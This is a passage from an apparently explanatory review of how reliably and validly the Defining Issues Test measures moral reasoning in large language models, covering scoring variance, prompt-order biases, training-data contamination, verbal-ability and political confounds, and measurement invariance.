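Repeated runs of a model come from a single respondent, so the spread of their scores measures how consistently the model answers rather than how much respondents differ. In Han and Chua's experiment, the standard deviations of the P score across runs were between 1.14 and 2.88, whereas Rest and colleagues found a standard deviation of 13.1 among graduate students. The 5.4-point difference between Claude 4 and Claude 4.1 is about four times the typical standard deviation across runs but less than half the standard deviation among students, so a researcher could call it very large or modest depending on which one they divide by.

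Significance tests have the same problem. Han and Chua used Welch's ANOVA, which tests whether several groups have the same average, and treated each run as a separate observation, so the result applies only to the five DIT-2 stories, asked with the same prompts. With no new dilemmas, increasing the number of runs from 10 to 100 would make the standard errors about three times smaller and could make a trivial difference statistically significant.

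Khandelwal and colleagues' tests across languages are open to a similar objection. All the Hindi runs for a given story used the same translation, so one badly translated item could lower every score. A significant difference shows that a model answered the English and Hindi texts differently, but that item alone could be the cause.

Huang treats the dilemma as the unit of analysis, so the margins of error depend on how much the results vary between dilemmas, of which each comparison had at most 18. Huang notes that the study's 1.35 million model calls make the cell estimates stable but do not add degrees of freedom.

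This approach makes the differences between the models' 2023 scores look much less certain. GPT-4 beat ChatGPT by 7.6 points on average and led on six of the nine stories. But the gap varied so much from story to story (a standard deviation of 16.4) that if the two models were equally good overall, one or the other would still lead by at least this much about one time in five. The 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-4's own average runs from about 42 to 69, or from the level of an average adult to well above the usual range for graduate students. Detecting a 7.6-point difference reliably would take about 40 dilemmas, but DIT-1, DIT-2 and the four new dilemmas provide only 15 in total.

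These calculations treat the nine stories as a sample of the moral problems a model might be given. Someone interested only in these nine stories can ignore the variation between them, but Tanmay and colleagues make claims about moral reasoning in general, so the wider margins apply.

### Swapping the options and rewording the question

Some changes to a prompt should change a model's answer. People's moral judgments depend on how vivid the harm is and how close the people involved are to each other, and *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tests models on such changes. But it is a problem if a model's answer depends on which option comes first. The DIT studies at most shuffled the options and didn't test different wordings of the instructions, so we have to look at other moral tasks to see how large these effects can be.

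*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the task closest to the DIT's ranking. The researchers showed five models pairs of sentences describing moral violations, such as physical harm and disloyalty, and asked which was worse. Seven kinds of violation gave 21 pairs, and each pair was presented in both orders at six levels of severity. In 36 of the resulting 60 sets of 21 choices, the choices fitted a single ranking from worst to least bad. Random choices would do so about once in 400 sets.

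But reversing the order within the pairs changed the ranking or the pattern of contradictions in 26 of 30 cases. Some of these changes may have been small, because even two violations swapping places counted as a change. Others were large. In one set, physical harm moved from the worst violation in Grok's ranking to the second least bad.

Averaging hid the problem, because four of the five models had a coherent ranking once Wasson and colleagues pooled the results over both orders and all levels of severity. These rankings put physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. A P score averaged over 48 prompts could likewise describe priorities that GPT-4 never showed in any single run. The effect may differ in size on the Defining Issues Test, because these models compared two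 sentences at a time instead of 12 items, and they answered without reasoning first.

Rating scales have order effects too. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), models answered survey questions as if they were members of various demographic groups, and reversing the answer scale moved their average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the DIT's five-point scale, that would be 0.8 of a point. The P score doesn't use the ratings. N2 has some protection because it uses the difference between two average ratings, which stays the same if a model rates everything 0.8 higher, unless the ratings hit the top of the scale.

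Huang's July 2026 study concerns yes-or-no questions. When a model is asked whether it approves of an action, a "no" may reflect disapproval, a bias towards the word "no", or a bias towards whichever option comes last. Huang asked each question in both directions ("approve" and "oppose") and listed the two answers in both orders, which separates the effect of the word from the effect of its position. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B to test whether a model still leaned towards the affirmative verdict.

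Huang measured each bias on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible. With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the option printed last, but hardly any (0.04) towards the affirmative verdict. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, the usual check of asking the question both ways showed almost no bias (0.08), but the model had a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. An evaluator who relied on the usual check would have picked Luna as one of the least biased models.

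These biases affect the DIT's first question, which asks what the character should do. The answer doesn't count towards the P score, but the biases could explain some of the verdicts. Khandelwal and colleagues report that GPT-4 mostly chose the "should not" option across languages, while Llama2-Chat tended to choose "should". The researchers shuffled the order of the verdicts but asked each question in only one direction, so a general leaning towards "should not" would look the same as a series of moral decisions. They could check for this by also asking whether Timmy should miss the wedding to fix the bug. A biased verdict might also affect the ranking indirectly, especially in Han and Chua's three-step procedure, which asked for the verdict first.

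Ratings were much steadier than yes-or-no answers. When Huang had models rate how acceptable each action was, using 24 versions of the question with different scales and wordings, the results typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the yes-or-no biases reached 0.91. If the same is true of the DIT, N2 should be more stable than P, because N2 also uses the ratings. That would fit the two studies of GPT-4o, which disagreed by 15 points on P and only 3 on N2. However, rating an action's acceptability isn't the same as rating an item's importance, so Huang's result may not carry over to the DIT.

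More reasoning didn't reliably remove the biases. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its highest reasoning setting, but Luna's preference for the affirmative verdict ranged from 0.16 to 0.42 across settings. The DIT studies haven't compared the same model at different reasoning settings, so the effect of more reasoning on P scores is unknown.

A model's score can depend on how the prompt specifies the answer. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, asked models to supply the missing premises or conclusions of philosophical arguments and scored the answers from 0 to 1. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to list raised its score on the missing-premise questions from 0.51 to 0.66. Asking for only the most likely conclusion helped GPT-5.1 but cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's score to 0.20. The DIT always asks for four items, so uncertainty about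 how many to give shouldn't affect it. But a short explanation of what counts as an argument also raised three models' scores by 0.07 to 0.11 on some prompts, and DIT prompts could similarly vary in how fully they explain "importance".

Telling a model to play a character can also change its moral judgments, much as King's letter reversed ChatGPT's verdict in Han's trial. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) gave 15 models a questionnaire about moral values under different personas. Changing the persona shifted the models' answers by similar amounts. But when the same persona took the questionnaire repeatedly, some models' answers varied more than ten times as much as others', and the Claude models' answers varied least. Ten runs may therefore be too few for some chatbots even if they are plenty for Claude.

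The direction of the shift is harder to predict. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), adding a persona led GPT-4o to assign more blame to the narrator of a dilemma, but led Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B to assign less. Finding that a persona raises one model's P score therefore gives little reason to expect that it will raise another's.

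## Had the models already seen the test?

The models were probably trained on text about the DIT, and some may have been trained on parts of the test itself. Shuffling the items or rewording the prompt can't correct for that. Rest and colleagues printed a complete DIT-2 story with all 12 of its items in 1999. Kohlberg's theory appears in far more places than the items do, and a reader can use it to work out which items earn points.

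But the models can't simply have known the key and applied it. GPT-4 averaged 55.68 on the nine stories used by Tanmay and colleagues, whereas a respondent who ranked the items by the key would have scored 96.67.

### What a model could have learned

Reading the items alone shouldn't raise a score much, because it doesn't show which ones earn points. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development offers some support for this, reporting little evidence that taking the DIT once raises a person's score the next time. The items would help a model more if it had also seen the key or somebody's high-scoring answers. Seeing an average person's answers could just as easily keep its score down.

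Discussions of the dilemmas in the training data could raise a model's score even if the test items were absent. The Heinz dilemma appears regularly in psychology textbooks, which often illustrate Kohlberg's stages with sample answers about whether Heinz should steal the drug. In these answers, arguing that a life matters more than a property right counts as advanced reasoning, so a model trained on them might favour any item that resembles that argument.

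If having seen the test were a major source of the models' points, Heinz should stand out from the less famous stories. In the English scores that Khandelwal and colleagues published for each dilemma, it does so only for GPT-4. Measured by points above random ranking, Heinz comes second of the nine stories for GPT-4, fifth for Llama2-Chat and sixth for ChatGPT.

Knowledge of Kohlberg's theory could help a model on every story, including new ones. A model that has learned the order of his stages can estimate the value of an item it has never seen. Even a model that only associates talk of rights and fairness with mature moral thinking may rank such items highly without recognising the test.

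It is legitimate to learn from moral arguments, and philosophers presumably owe some of their high DIT scores to what they have read. A score becomes misleading when the respondent has learned what the test rewards instead of coming to care about the principles. These are hard to tell apart in a model, because a model can learn both from the same page of a psychology textbook.

### What is public

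The Center for the Study of Ethical Development controls who gets the test. Under its *Ordering Procedure and Scoring Service for the DIT*, a researcher submits an order form and receives an authorised copy by email once the center approves the order. Scoring costs $5.50 per participant and the DIT-1 manual costs $50, but the DIT-2 key isn't for sale.

Some items have been published despite these controls. Rest and colleagues published one story with its items, but without its key, in an article that is freely available online. In the story, a father named Mustaq Singh considers stealing food. They say that DIT-2 items closely parallel those in DIT-1, with changes to the wording and order. Two of the Singh items, on upholding the community's laws and on whether a loving father would naturally steal, are near copies of items for Heinz. Training on this story would therefore have exposed a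 model to part of the Heinz questionnaire in different words.

Other researchers have published items too. *Validity study using factor analyses on the Defining Issues Test-2* refers readers to the center for the full test because of copyright, but quotes one item from the doctor story. One item reveals little, though any of the hundreds of other DIT studies might quote a different one. *Moral judgement among university students in Ica*, a 2023 study from Peru, includes the full six-story questionnaire in its supplementary data. The study used the questionnaire in Spanish. Theses and older books are also likely sources because their appendices often reproduce questionnaires, but it's unclear how many contain the DIT.

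The bDIT form is publicly available on the Open Science Framework, where Han also posted the full transcript of his test of ChatGPT. He posted it too late to affect the version he tested, but companies may have used it to train later models. The transcript would be a poor guide to getting a high score, because ChatGPT did slightly worse than the average undergraduate.

The theory behind the key is public. On its website, the Center for the Study of Ethical Development lists majority vote, due process and basic rights among postconventional considerations, and explains what the M items are for.

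With that much information, a reader can work out much of the key to Singh's story. The items on what values will be the basis for social cooperation and whether laws are getting in the way of the most basic claim of any member of a society both look postconventional. "Is the epitome of eating reconcilable with the culpability of stealing?" is almost certainly an M item. A model trained on text about Kohlberg could make the same guesses, so restricting access to the key gives limited protection.

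Han assumed, and later in the paper stated as fact, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT only on general text, not on material specific to moral philosophy or psychology. But even if he was right, a large body of general text is likely to include encyclopedia articles about Kohlberg and students' notes on the Heinz dilemma.

### Do new stories rule out contamination?

Tanmay and colleagues say that their four new dilemmas rule out contamination. This is reasonable for the items themselves and the seven models they tested, since a model can't memorise a story written after its training. But they printed all four stories and their 48 items in the paper, so the claim may not hold for later models. DeepSeek-R1, for example, could have been trained on the new dilemmas before Marjanović and colleagues used them to test it.

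New stories also can't prevent a model from using Kohlberg's theory. The new items may make this easier, because they are more explicit than Rest's fragments and closer to standard descriptions of the stages. Someone who had read one paragraph about Kohlberg could match many of the Timmy items to the right stages.

Memorisation could have raised ChatGPT's and Llama2-Chat's scores on the original stories even though both models scored higher on the new dilemmas, because the new items may have been easier. If memorisation added 10 points on the original stories and transparent wording added 25 on the new ones, a model would still score 15 points higher on the new ones.

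Giving both sets of stories to people would help show whether the models had already seen the test. If people also scored about 20 points higher on the new stories, the difference between the sets could explain ChatGPT's gap. GPT-4's lack of such a gap would then suggest that something had raised its scores on the original stories.

### Measuring contamination in other questionnaires

Researchers can also test directly what a model knows about a questionnaire. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models this way, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. (Jongwook Han of Seoul National University is not the psychologist who tested ChatGPT.) They used four questionnaires, on personality, values, moral foundations and "dark" traits such as narcissism, but did not include the DIT.

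In one task, they gave a model a questionnaire's name and an item number, asked for the item's exact wording, and measured how close the answer was in meaning to the real item, with 1 as a perfect match. In another, they hid an item's most informative word and asked the model to supply it. They also asked which trait each item measures, how many points each answer earns, and which answer would produce a given target score.

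| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall an item from its number (similarity) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a general description of the trait |
| Supply the hidden word (share correct) | 0.39 | 0.79 | No chance level available |
| Match an item to its trait (accuracy, 0 to 1) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 for guessing among five traits |
| Give the points for each answer (average error) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 for guessing on a five-point scale |
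| Hit a target score (average error) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 for guessing on a five-point scale |

Han and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires are contaminated, especially those on personality and values. GPT-5's results on the first two tasks are good evidence that it remembers many items. The evidence for the average model is weaker. Its attempts to recall an item were no closer to the real wording than a general description of the trait would be. It supplied the hidden word 39 percent of the time, but some of these words may be easy to guess from the rest of the sentence.

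The other three tasks don't require any memory of the questionnaire. A model can tell that an item about being talkative measures extraversion because it understands the word "talkative", and the prompt lists the traits to choose from. Among individual models, the ability to hit a target depended little on remembering the items. GPT-5 nano, a small version of GPT-5, produced items that matched the originals no better than a general description would (0.28), but it hit its targets as accurately as GPT-5 did. GPT-4o recalled items better (0.40), but its average error on targets was 0.77.

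So a model that understands what a questionnaire is about can often control its score. For the DIT, this ability matters more than item memorisation, because the test's items are hard to obtain and its theory is easy to find. Han and colleagues didn't test whether models use it without being asked, so their results don't show how much contamination affects an ordinary score.

### Checks for the DIT

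The same methods would work on the DIT with a few changes. To test for memorised items, a researcher could give a model the story and the first few words of an item, then ask for the rest. M items would work best. A model might guess from the story that an item will mention the law, but it could not guess that one will mention "the epitome of eating". If it completed several M items correctly, it would almost certainly have seen them before. Correct completions of ordinary items would mean less, and the researcher would need to compare them with the model's success on unpublished items written in the same style.

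A model that fails may still have seen the items. It might refuse to reproduce copyrighted text, or it might recognise an item that it can't recite. The researcher could also show it each real item alongside three paraphrases and ask which is the original. Picking the original much more than a quarter of the time would suggest that the model had seen the items, as long as people who had never seen the test couldn't do the same.

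Another check is to ask the model which stage each item represents. If it does badly, knowledge of the theory probably doesn't explain a high P score. If it does well on both the original stories and unpublished ones, it can apply the theory well enough to work out the key. If it does well only on the originals, its training data more likely included the key or a discussion of those items.

Debatable items, which experts working without the key assign to a different stage from the official one, would be especially informative. A model that had only learned the theory should tend to make the same mistakes as the experts, while one that had memorised the key should give the official answers. Anyone who buys the DIT-1 manual could run this check on that test's postconventional items, but the center would have to take part in a check on DIT-2.

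The researcher could also ask the model to aim for a particular score. On DIT-1, a respondent who knows which items to avoid can score 0, while someone ranking items at random would score 0 on all six stories only about once in 20,000 tries. But a model could also score 0 without knowing the key, by playing a selfish character who cares only about money and reputation. A model that couldn't lower its score at all probably didn't understand the items or the request.

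Asking the model for the highest possible score would better test whether it knows the scoring key. A respondent who only wants to look good might rank upholding the law first and protecting people's rights second, while one who knows the key would leave the law out of the ranking. The prompt shouldn't mention Kohlberg or principles, since that would reveal the answer.

If GPT-4's score rose from about 56 to 90 when it was asked for the highest score, it would clearly have learned what the test rewards, but it wouldn't be fully using that knowledge in its ordinary answers. If its score stayed at 56, such knowledge would be a poor explanation for its ordinary score. Asking for the highest score would be uninformative only for a model that already scored near the maximum, and the highest P score so far is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 72.

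## Does the evidence that supports the test in people carry over to models?

Ruling out contamination would remove one explanation of a high score, but it wouldn't show what the score measures. To explain what it measures in people, Rest and colleagues draw on more than 400 published articles and group the evidence under seven criteria. Each criterion is a result we should see if the DIT measures the development of moral judgment.

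| Criterion | Main evidence in people |
|---|---|
| Differences between groups | Education accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the variation in scores, in samples from junior high school to PhD level |
| Growth over time | Students gain 0.80 standard deviations between the first and last year of college (about a dozen studies, 755 students) |
| Related abilities | Correlations in the 0.60s with tests of moral comprehension |
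| Response to teaching | Gains of 0.41 standard deviations after discussing dilemmas, against 0.09 in comparison groups |
| Conduct and professional decisions | Statistically significant links for 32 of 47 measures |
| Political attitudes and choices | Correlations mostly between 0.40 and 0.65 |
| Reliability | About 0.8, both for internal consistency and for taking the test again |

The seven results are more convincing together than separately, because a rival explanation of the scores has to fit all of them. But they all concern people, and models may produce their answers in a different way. Each criterion except conduct has a rough equivalent that researchers could test in models, though they have barely begun to do so. The conduct criterion requires evidence of how models act.

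### Groups, growth and teaching

Education is a useful criterion because researchers can find out how much schooling people have had without giving them the DIT. Models have no obvious equivalent. Their size and release date are sometimes public, but we have no independent reason to think that a larger or newer model judges moral questions better. So GPT-4 outscoring GPT-3 does little to validate the test, especially as GPT-3 couldn't do the task.

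Researchers could create the groups themselves by training one copy of a model on arguments that appeal to shared principles, another on appeals to established rules and a third on appeals to personal advantage, leaving out anything about Kohlberg. They could then give the copies a version of the DIT with unpublished dilemmas and check whether the scores fall in the expected order. If the scores didn't distinguish these copies, the test's ranking of commercial chatbots would be hard to trust.

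The evidence on growth supports both the test and the order of the schemas. A ten-year study found gains among men and women, including people who never went to college. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.80 standard deviations means the average final-year student scores higher than about 79 percent of first-year students.

Comparing two releases of a chatbot isn't like testing one person at two ages, because the company may have changed almost everything about how it trained them. Scores also don't rise consistently from one release to the next, as Han and Chua found with Claude 4 and 4.1. Testing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training, would be a closer equivalent. If models from several developers came to prefer maintaining-norms items first and postconventional items later in training, that would support Rest's sequence. It wouldn't be surprising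 if they didn't, though, because a child encounters society's institutions gradually, while a model can read constitutional law and office rulebooks in any order.

A review of more than 50 studies found that teaching produced moderate gains, as one would expect if moral judgment develops slowly. For a model, the equivalent of a course would be further training on discussions of dilemmas, with a control copy trained on the same amount of unrelated text. A prompt is a poor substitute, because if one sentence of instructions raised a model's score by 30 points, that would suggest that the score depends on the instructions rather than on anything lasting. Han came closest to a teaching experiment when he gave ChatGPT King's letter, but he didn't repeat the questionnaire afterwards.

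### Comprehension without preference

The third criterion is directly relevant to schema theory, which predicts that people who can't follow postconventional arguments will tend not to choose them. The correlations with moral comprehension fit this theory. DIT scores are also related to how well people recall and reconstruct postconventional arguments.

A recent chatbot can probably explain the point of almost every DIT item, whether it appeals to friendship, the law or basic rights. If so, differences in understanding can't explain why it ranks one kind of item above another, and we'd have to look for another cause, such as the answers that people rewarded during its training. A low score also wouldn't suggest, as it does for people, that the respondent has yet to acquire a schema.

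Whether the evidence carries over depends on how well models understand moral arguments, which is still somewhat uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 did only moderately well when Kierans and colleagues asked it to supply missing premises. Researchers could give a few dozen models both the DIT and a similar task. A strong correlation between the two scores would resemble the human result. If models understood the arguments well but their P scores varied widely, that would suggest that the test works differently in models.

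### Political attitudes and reliability

The human evidence on political attitudes includes a study of two churches by Narvaez, Getz and colleagues (1999), *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies*. They chose a conservative Baptist congregation and a liberal United Church of Christ congregation in the same neighbourhood of Minneapolis–Saint Paul, each with about 300 members. They mailed questionnaires to 100 members of each and kept the 96 responses that were complete and passed the DIT's checks.

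The researchers combined DIT scores with measures of religious belief and political identity to predict people's opinions on issues such as abortion, free speech and the rights of the accused. The combination correlated with those opinions at 0.79, accounting for about 62 percent of the variation. The correlation was probably higher than it would be in the general population because the researchers sampled two contrasting churches. They report that the formula replicated the finding in a secular sample.

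A researcher could give models the same questionnaires, but a positive result would be weaker evidence than it is in people. Models learn from text in which people who write about individual rights often take liberal positions. A model could reproduce that association without using a moral schema to reach its political opinions. Companies may also train chatbots not to take sides on abortion or similar issues, which would weaken the correlation for reasons unrelated to moral judgment.

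The reliability statistics reported for people depend on differences between test-takers, so they can't be calculated from a single chatbot, even one that gives similar scores run after run, as some do. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, is high when people who do well on one part of a test also tend to do well on the others. A retest correlation is high when people rank in roughly the same order when they retake the test.

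Alpha, calculated from the English scores of GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat, is about 0.33 across all nine dilemmas, 0.87 for the five original ones and negative for the four new ones. Three respondents are far too few for a reliable estimate, but GPT-4 leads on the original dilemmas and trails on the new ones, so the two sets may not measure the same thing in these models.

### Is it verbal ability?

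A test can meet many of these criteria and still measure something other than what its name suggests. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995), in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability?*, argued that the DIT largely measures skill with language. In their two studies, intellectually gifted adolescents (the top 0.5 percent) outscored both their average-ability peers and college freshmen four to five years older.

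The adolescents' higher scores are awkward for a test of moral development, since the freshmen had more education and experience of society. After examining other psychological variables, Sanders and colleagues attributed the adolescents' advantage to verbal ability. They advised researchers to measure verbal ability whenever they study moral reasoning, to tell whether the moral test adds any information beyond it.

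Rest's group replied that it does. They cite a review of more than 20 studies in which DIT scores predicted the results in the table better than verbal ability or political attitudes could alone. They also argue that verbal ability can't explain a pattern in more than 40,000 questionnaires.

Of the types described earlier, type 4 respondents clearly prefer maintaining norms items and type 6 respondents postconventional ones. Type 5 respondents lean towards postconventional items but rate the three schemas more evenly. They are older and better educated on average than type 4 respondents, yet they find the test harder than either neighbouring type does. They answer "can't decide" more often, are less consistent from story to story, and give ratings that agree less well with their rankings and verdicts.

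Schema theory predicts this dip, because people moving between two ways of thinking should find decisions harder. If the test measured only verbal skill, performance should improve fairly steadily from type 4 to type 6, so the dip is good evidence that the test also measures something else. But a P score could still depend heavily on verbal ability, even if the pattern of someone's ratings contains other information.

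The objection is more serious for language models because they learned from text and show their abilities mainly by producing it. High-scoring models might favour postconventional items because these tend to use abstract, educated language. DeepSeek-R1 writes fluently and scored only 35, so verbal skill isn't enough for a high score, but this doesn't show that the high-scoring models were responding to the moral content.

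Researchers could separate the effect of wording from that of content by writing each item in both simple and elaborate language. A simple postconventional item might ask whether everyone affected would get a fair say, while an elaborate personal interest item might ask whether the course of action would optimise Timmy's prospects for professional advancement. A model that responds to principles should still rank the first higher. If it switched to the second, vocabulary would explain much of its score. The DIT's M items already provide a weaker version of this check.

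Rest's evidence from the types hasn't carried over either. The comparison in people depends on having several types, but all four of Han and Chua's chatbots were type 7 in every run, so their results can't show whether less settled profiles go with more indecision. Testing a wider range of models might show this, and researchers already collect the verdicts, ratings and rankings they would need.

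### Can a conservative score like a radical?

A second objection is that the DIT rewards liberal politics. In 1983, Emler, Renwick and Malone claimed that moral reasoning and political attitudes were "by and large one and the same thing", after finding that conservatives could raise their scores by answering as radicals. If conservatives can choose postconventional items when they pretend to be radicals, their usual low scores may reflect what they believe rather than what they can understand.

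Later experiments with accounting students supported the objection. *DIT scores and political ideology* (Bean, Bernardi and Massey, 2001) describes two by Fisher and Sweeney. In the first, 112 students took a short DIT as themselves, then again two weeks later as someone "extremely conservative" or "extremely liberal". Their scores fell in the conservative role and rose in the liberal one.

In the second study, 221 students took the full six-dilemma test once. Some got the normal instructions, and the others were asked to identify the statements meant to represent the highest level of moral judgment. Liberals scored higher than moderates and conservatives under the normal instructions, but the three groups had similar scores under the new ones. Conservatives given the new instructions scored higher than those given the normal ones, which suggests that conservatives could recognise advanced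 items but didn't usually choose them. Liberals scored somewhat lower under the new instructions, though the evidence for that difference was weak.

Other experiments suggest that people can't raise their scores at will. In a 1975 experiment that Bean and colleagues also describe, McGeorge had three groups take the test twice. One group followed the normal instructions both times, another tried to "fake good" once, and the third tried to "fake bad" once. Only faking bad changed the scores significantly. In *Moral Development and the Ability to Fake in a Moral Judgment Test*, Hau found that Chinese junior high school students couldn't raise their scores even when told to pretend to be someone with high principles of justice.

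These results can be reconciled. An adult who wants to look good may think that showing respect for the law raises the score, whereas an instruction to answer as an extreme liberal is a better hint about the scoring key. Hau's instruction also hinted at the key, but his participants were younger and may not have understood the more advanced items. Comprehension could therefore limit adolescents' scores, while adults' scores depend more on which items they endorse.

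Bean and colleagues dispute Fisher and Sweeney's findings. They gave the short test twice to 98 accounting students and found no significant effect of political role. But they divided the students among three treatment groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also question the way Fisher and Sweeney classified students, because only the middle point of a seven-point scale counted as politically moderate. *The Influence of Political Ideology on DIT Scores*, a related study of 115 students, makes the same criticism. Reclassifying students could change the comparison between liberals and conservatives, but it wouldn't explain why their answers changed when they took on a role.

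Thoma and colleagues (1999), in *What does the DIT measure?*, concede that instructions to play a role can change DIT scores, but reply that this gives no direct evidence about validity. They have a point, since an introvert can also answer a personality questionnaire as an extravert would, and that doesn't show that the questionnaire fails to measure extraversion under normal instructions. However, the DIT's designers say that people score low partly because they don't yet understand the advanced items, so an adult who can raise their score by changing roles is a bigger problem for the DIT than for an ordinary test of preferences.

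Rest's group also has evidence that politics isn't the whole explanation. Political identity doesn't account for the dip among type 5 respondents, and DIT scores still help predict the other criteria after researchers allow for political attitudes. Rest and colleagues report that even Emler had narrowed his claim by 1999 and thought that stage 4 items reflected the left–right divide but stage 5 items reflected something else.

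For models, the objection is about whose answers the score represents. A person who answers as a radical still has their own views, and under normal instructions they at least try to express them. But even a chatbot's usual manner comes partly from training in how an assistant should behave. Its ordinary P score may therefore describe that assistant character, and the same model might score very differently in another role.

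Researchers could test this directly by giving a model the DIT under normal, conservative and liberal instructions, using the same set of shuffled item orders for each. A large gap between the scores for the two political roles would show that the model can recognise different kinds of item and choose them on request. The normal score would then reflect the assistant's default preferences, which may still be worth knowing, rather than a limit on the model's moral understanding. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development also offers an index of humanitarian liberalism. Reporting it beside chatbots' P scores would help show how closely the two are correlated.

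### The same score from different causes

Comparing models with people requires measurement invariance, just as comparing speakers of different languages does. Suppose we could measure a respondent's real concern with moral principles on a scale from 0 to 10. Imagine that students' average P scores follow one rule and models' follow another:

Students: P = 10 + 9 × concern

Models: P = 45 + 2 × concern

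At a concern of 3, the students score 37 and the models 51. At 5, both groups score 55. At 7, the students score 73 and the models 59. The models start with extra points for some other reason, perhaps because the items' vocabulary raises their ratings, and concern adds little to their scores. A researcher who saw only the two scores of 55 could not know this.

In this example, the test lacks metric invariance, because one more point of concern raises P by 9 points in students and 2 in models. It therefore also lacks scalar invariance, which requires the starting points to match as well. Han (2023), in *Validating the behavioral Defining Issues Test across different genders*, says that comparing groups requires at least scalar invariance. The claim that GPT-4 reasons at graduate level depends on scalar invariance between GPT-4 and graduate students, which nobody has demonstrated.

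Han, the Alabama psychologist, tested the bDIT for invariance, meaning whether it measures moral reasoning the same way across groups. He compared students by gender, political affiliation and religion, using answers from more than 1,400 students at a public university in the southern United States. His statistical model treated each of the three dilemmas as a separate factor and general postconventional reasoning as a factor underlying all three. The model fitted almost equally well when he required the factor loadings, intercepts and residuals to be the same across groups. He also checked whether equally advanced students from different groups chose different reasons on particular items, and found no difference large enough to matter.

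These results support some comparisons between people. For example, Gungordu and colleagues report that men score higher than women on the two less advanced schemas at every age and education level. Such a difference is informative only if the test works the same way for both. Han's evidence gives some support for this in the bDIT, but he says that researchers still need to check the longer versions and samples from outside the United States.

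But invariance doesn't establish what a test measures. If every bDIT item measured liberalism equally well in Democrats and Republicans, the test could pass Han's checks and Emler's objection would still stand. Invariance testing compares each item with the rest of the test, so it can miss a bias that all the items share. For models, a preference for principled vocabulary could be such a bias.

Invariance between people and models would still be hard to test. Han included only groups of at least 100 people because smaller groups can make the calculations fail, and the largest DIT studies of models covered only seven models. Hundreds of runs of one model would count as one respondent. Giving that model hundreds of personas would create more variation, but the results would describe how it plays characters and might not apply to differences between models.

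An earlier step is to check the factor structure, meaning which items respondents tend to favour together. Rest's group did this with more than 44,000 questionnaires and reports that the results support the three schemas. The grouping is disputed even in people, however. The group acknowledges that Richards and Davison (1992) thought the key misclassified dozens of items for religious conservatives. Rest's group replies that wrongly grouped items would produce a meaningless jumble, whereas the schema scores show clear trends. That answers the objection for people in general, but an item could still mean something different to a religious minority.

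A factor analysis of models' responses might not find the three schemas. Models might group items by length, by abstract vocabulary, or by whether they support the verdict already given. Adding up the "postconventional" items would then still produce a P score, but the score would combine choices made for unrelated reasons. None of the DIT studies of models described here reports a factor analysis, and they tested too few models for one to be feasible.

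### Human tests or tests built for AI?

The lack of this evidence is one issue in a wider dispute about giving human psychological tests to language models. Some researchers use these tests as comparative benchmarks. An established questionnaire saves the work of writing a new one, lets different teams ask the same questions, and comes with human results for comparison. Tanmay and colleagues, for example, use the DIT to compare models with one another and with people.

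Using the DIT as a benchmark doesn't require believing that a model has schemas or has developed morally. If the score reliably distinguished models and predicted something important, it could be useful even if nobody knew what caused it. The DIT hasn't yet met either condition. GPT-4o's two scores differ by 15 points, and it's still an open question whether the test predicts what models do.

Other researchers, especially since 2025, have called for tests built for AI. They can argue that human tests rely on facts about people that may not hold for models, such as the link between understanding a moral argument and preferring it. Human questionnaires also don't account for problems that are rare in people but can arise with models, such as having read the scoring theory or changing character when prompted. A test for models could address those problems with new dilemmas, different wordings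 of the same consideration, and several roles for the model to answer in.

Comparing models with people is harder to justify than comparing models with each other. The claim that GPT-4 matches graduate students depends on invariance between two very different populations. Saying that GPT-4 favours certain items more than Llama2-Chat does under the same prompts is closer to describing the results, though it wouldn't show which model reasons better about morality.

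A new test would also lack the evidence the DIT has from studies of people, and designing it for AI wouldn't make it valid. A good first trial for either kind of test would be to give it to copies of a model trained to differ in known ways, because researchers would know in advance what it should detect.

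## Does picking a principled statement show the same thing as reasoning from one?

People recognise good moral reasons more easily than they produce them. Kohlberg's interviewers rarely heard stage 5 or 6 reasoning, but graduate students taking the DIT give about half their ranking points to items at those stages.

Language models seem to reverse the pattern. When researchers assign stages to models' explanations of their answers to a dilemma, nearly all the explanations are at stage 5 or 6, yet some of the same models get middling DIT scores. A low DIT score usually means that a person has not yet learned to think in a principled way, but if models do reverse the pattern, it can't mean that for them.

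### Thirteen models in their own words

The main evidence comes from *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, which Kasat, Singh and colleagues released in March 2026. They gave 13 models six dilemmas: Heinz, the trolley problem, a lifeboat, a doctor's truthfulness, stolen food and a broken promise. For each dilemma, they used three prompts, asking the model simply to respond, to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher. They collected three answers to each prompt and used a language model to assign each answer to one of Kohlberg's stages.

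| Stage | Models' answers | Typical people, according to Kasat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

86 percent of the answers were at stage 5 or 6, compared with about 20 percent for people. The models' averages ranged from 5.00 (Qwen3-32B) to 6.00 (Qwen3-235B), and even Ministral 8B, the smallest, averaged 5.17. The dilemma made little difference, with averages ranging from 5.28 for stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem.

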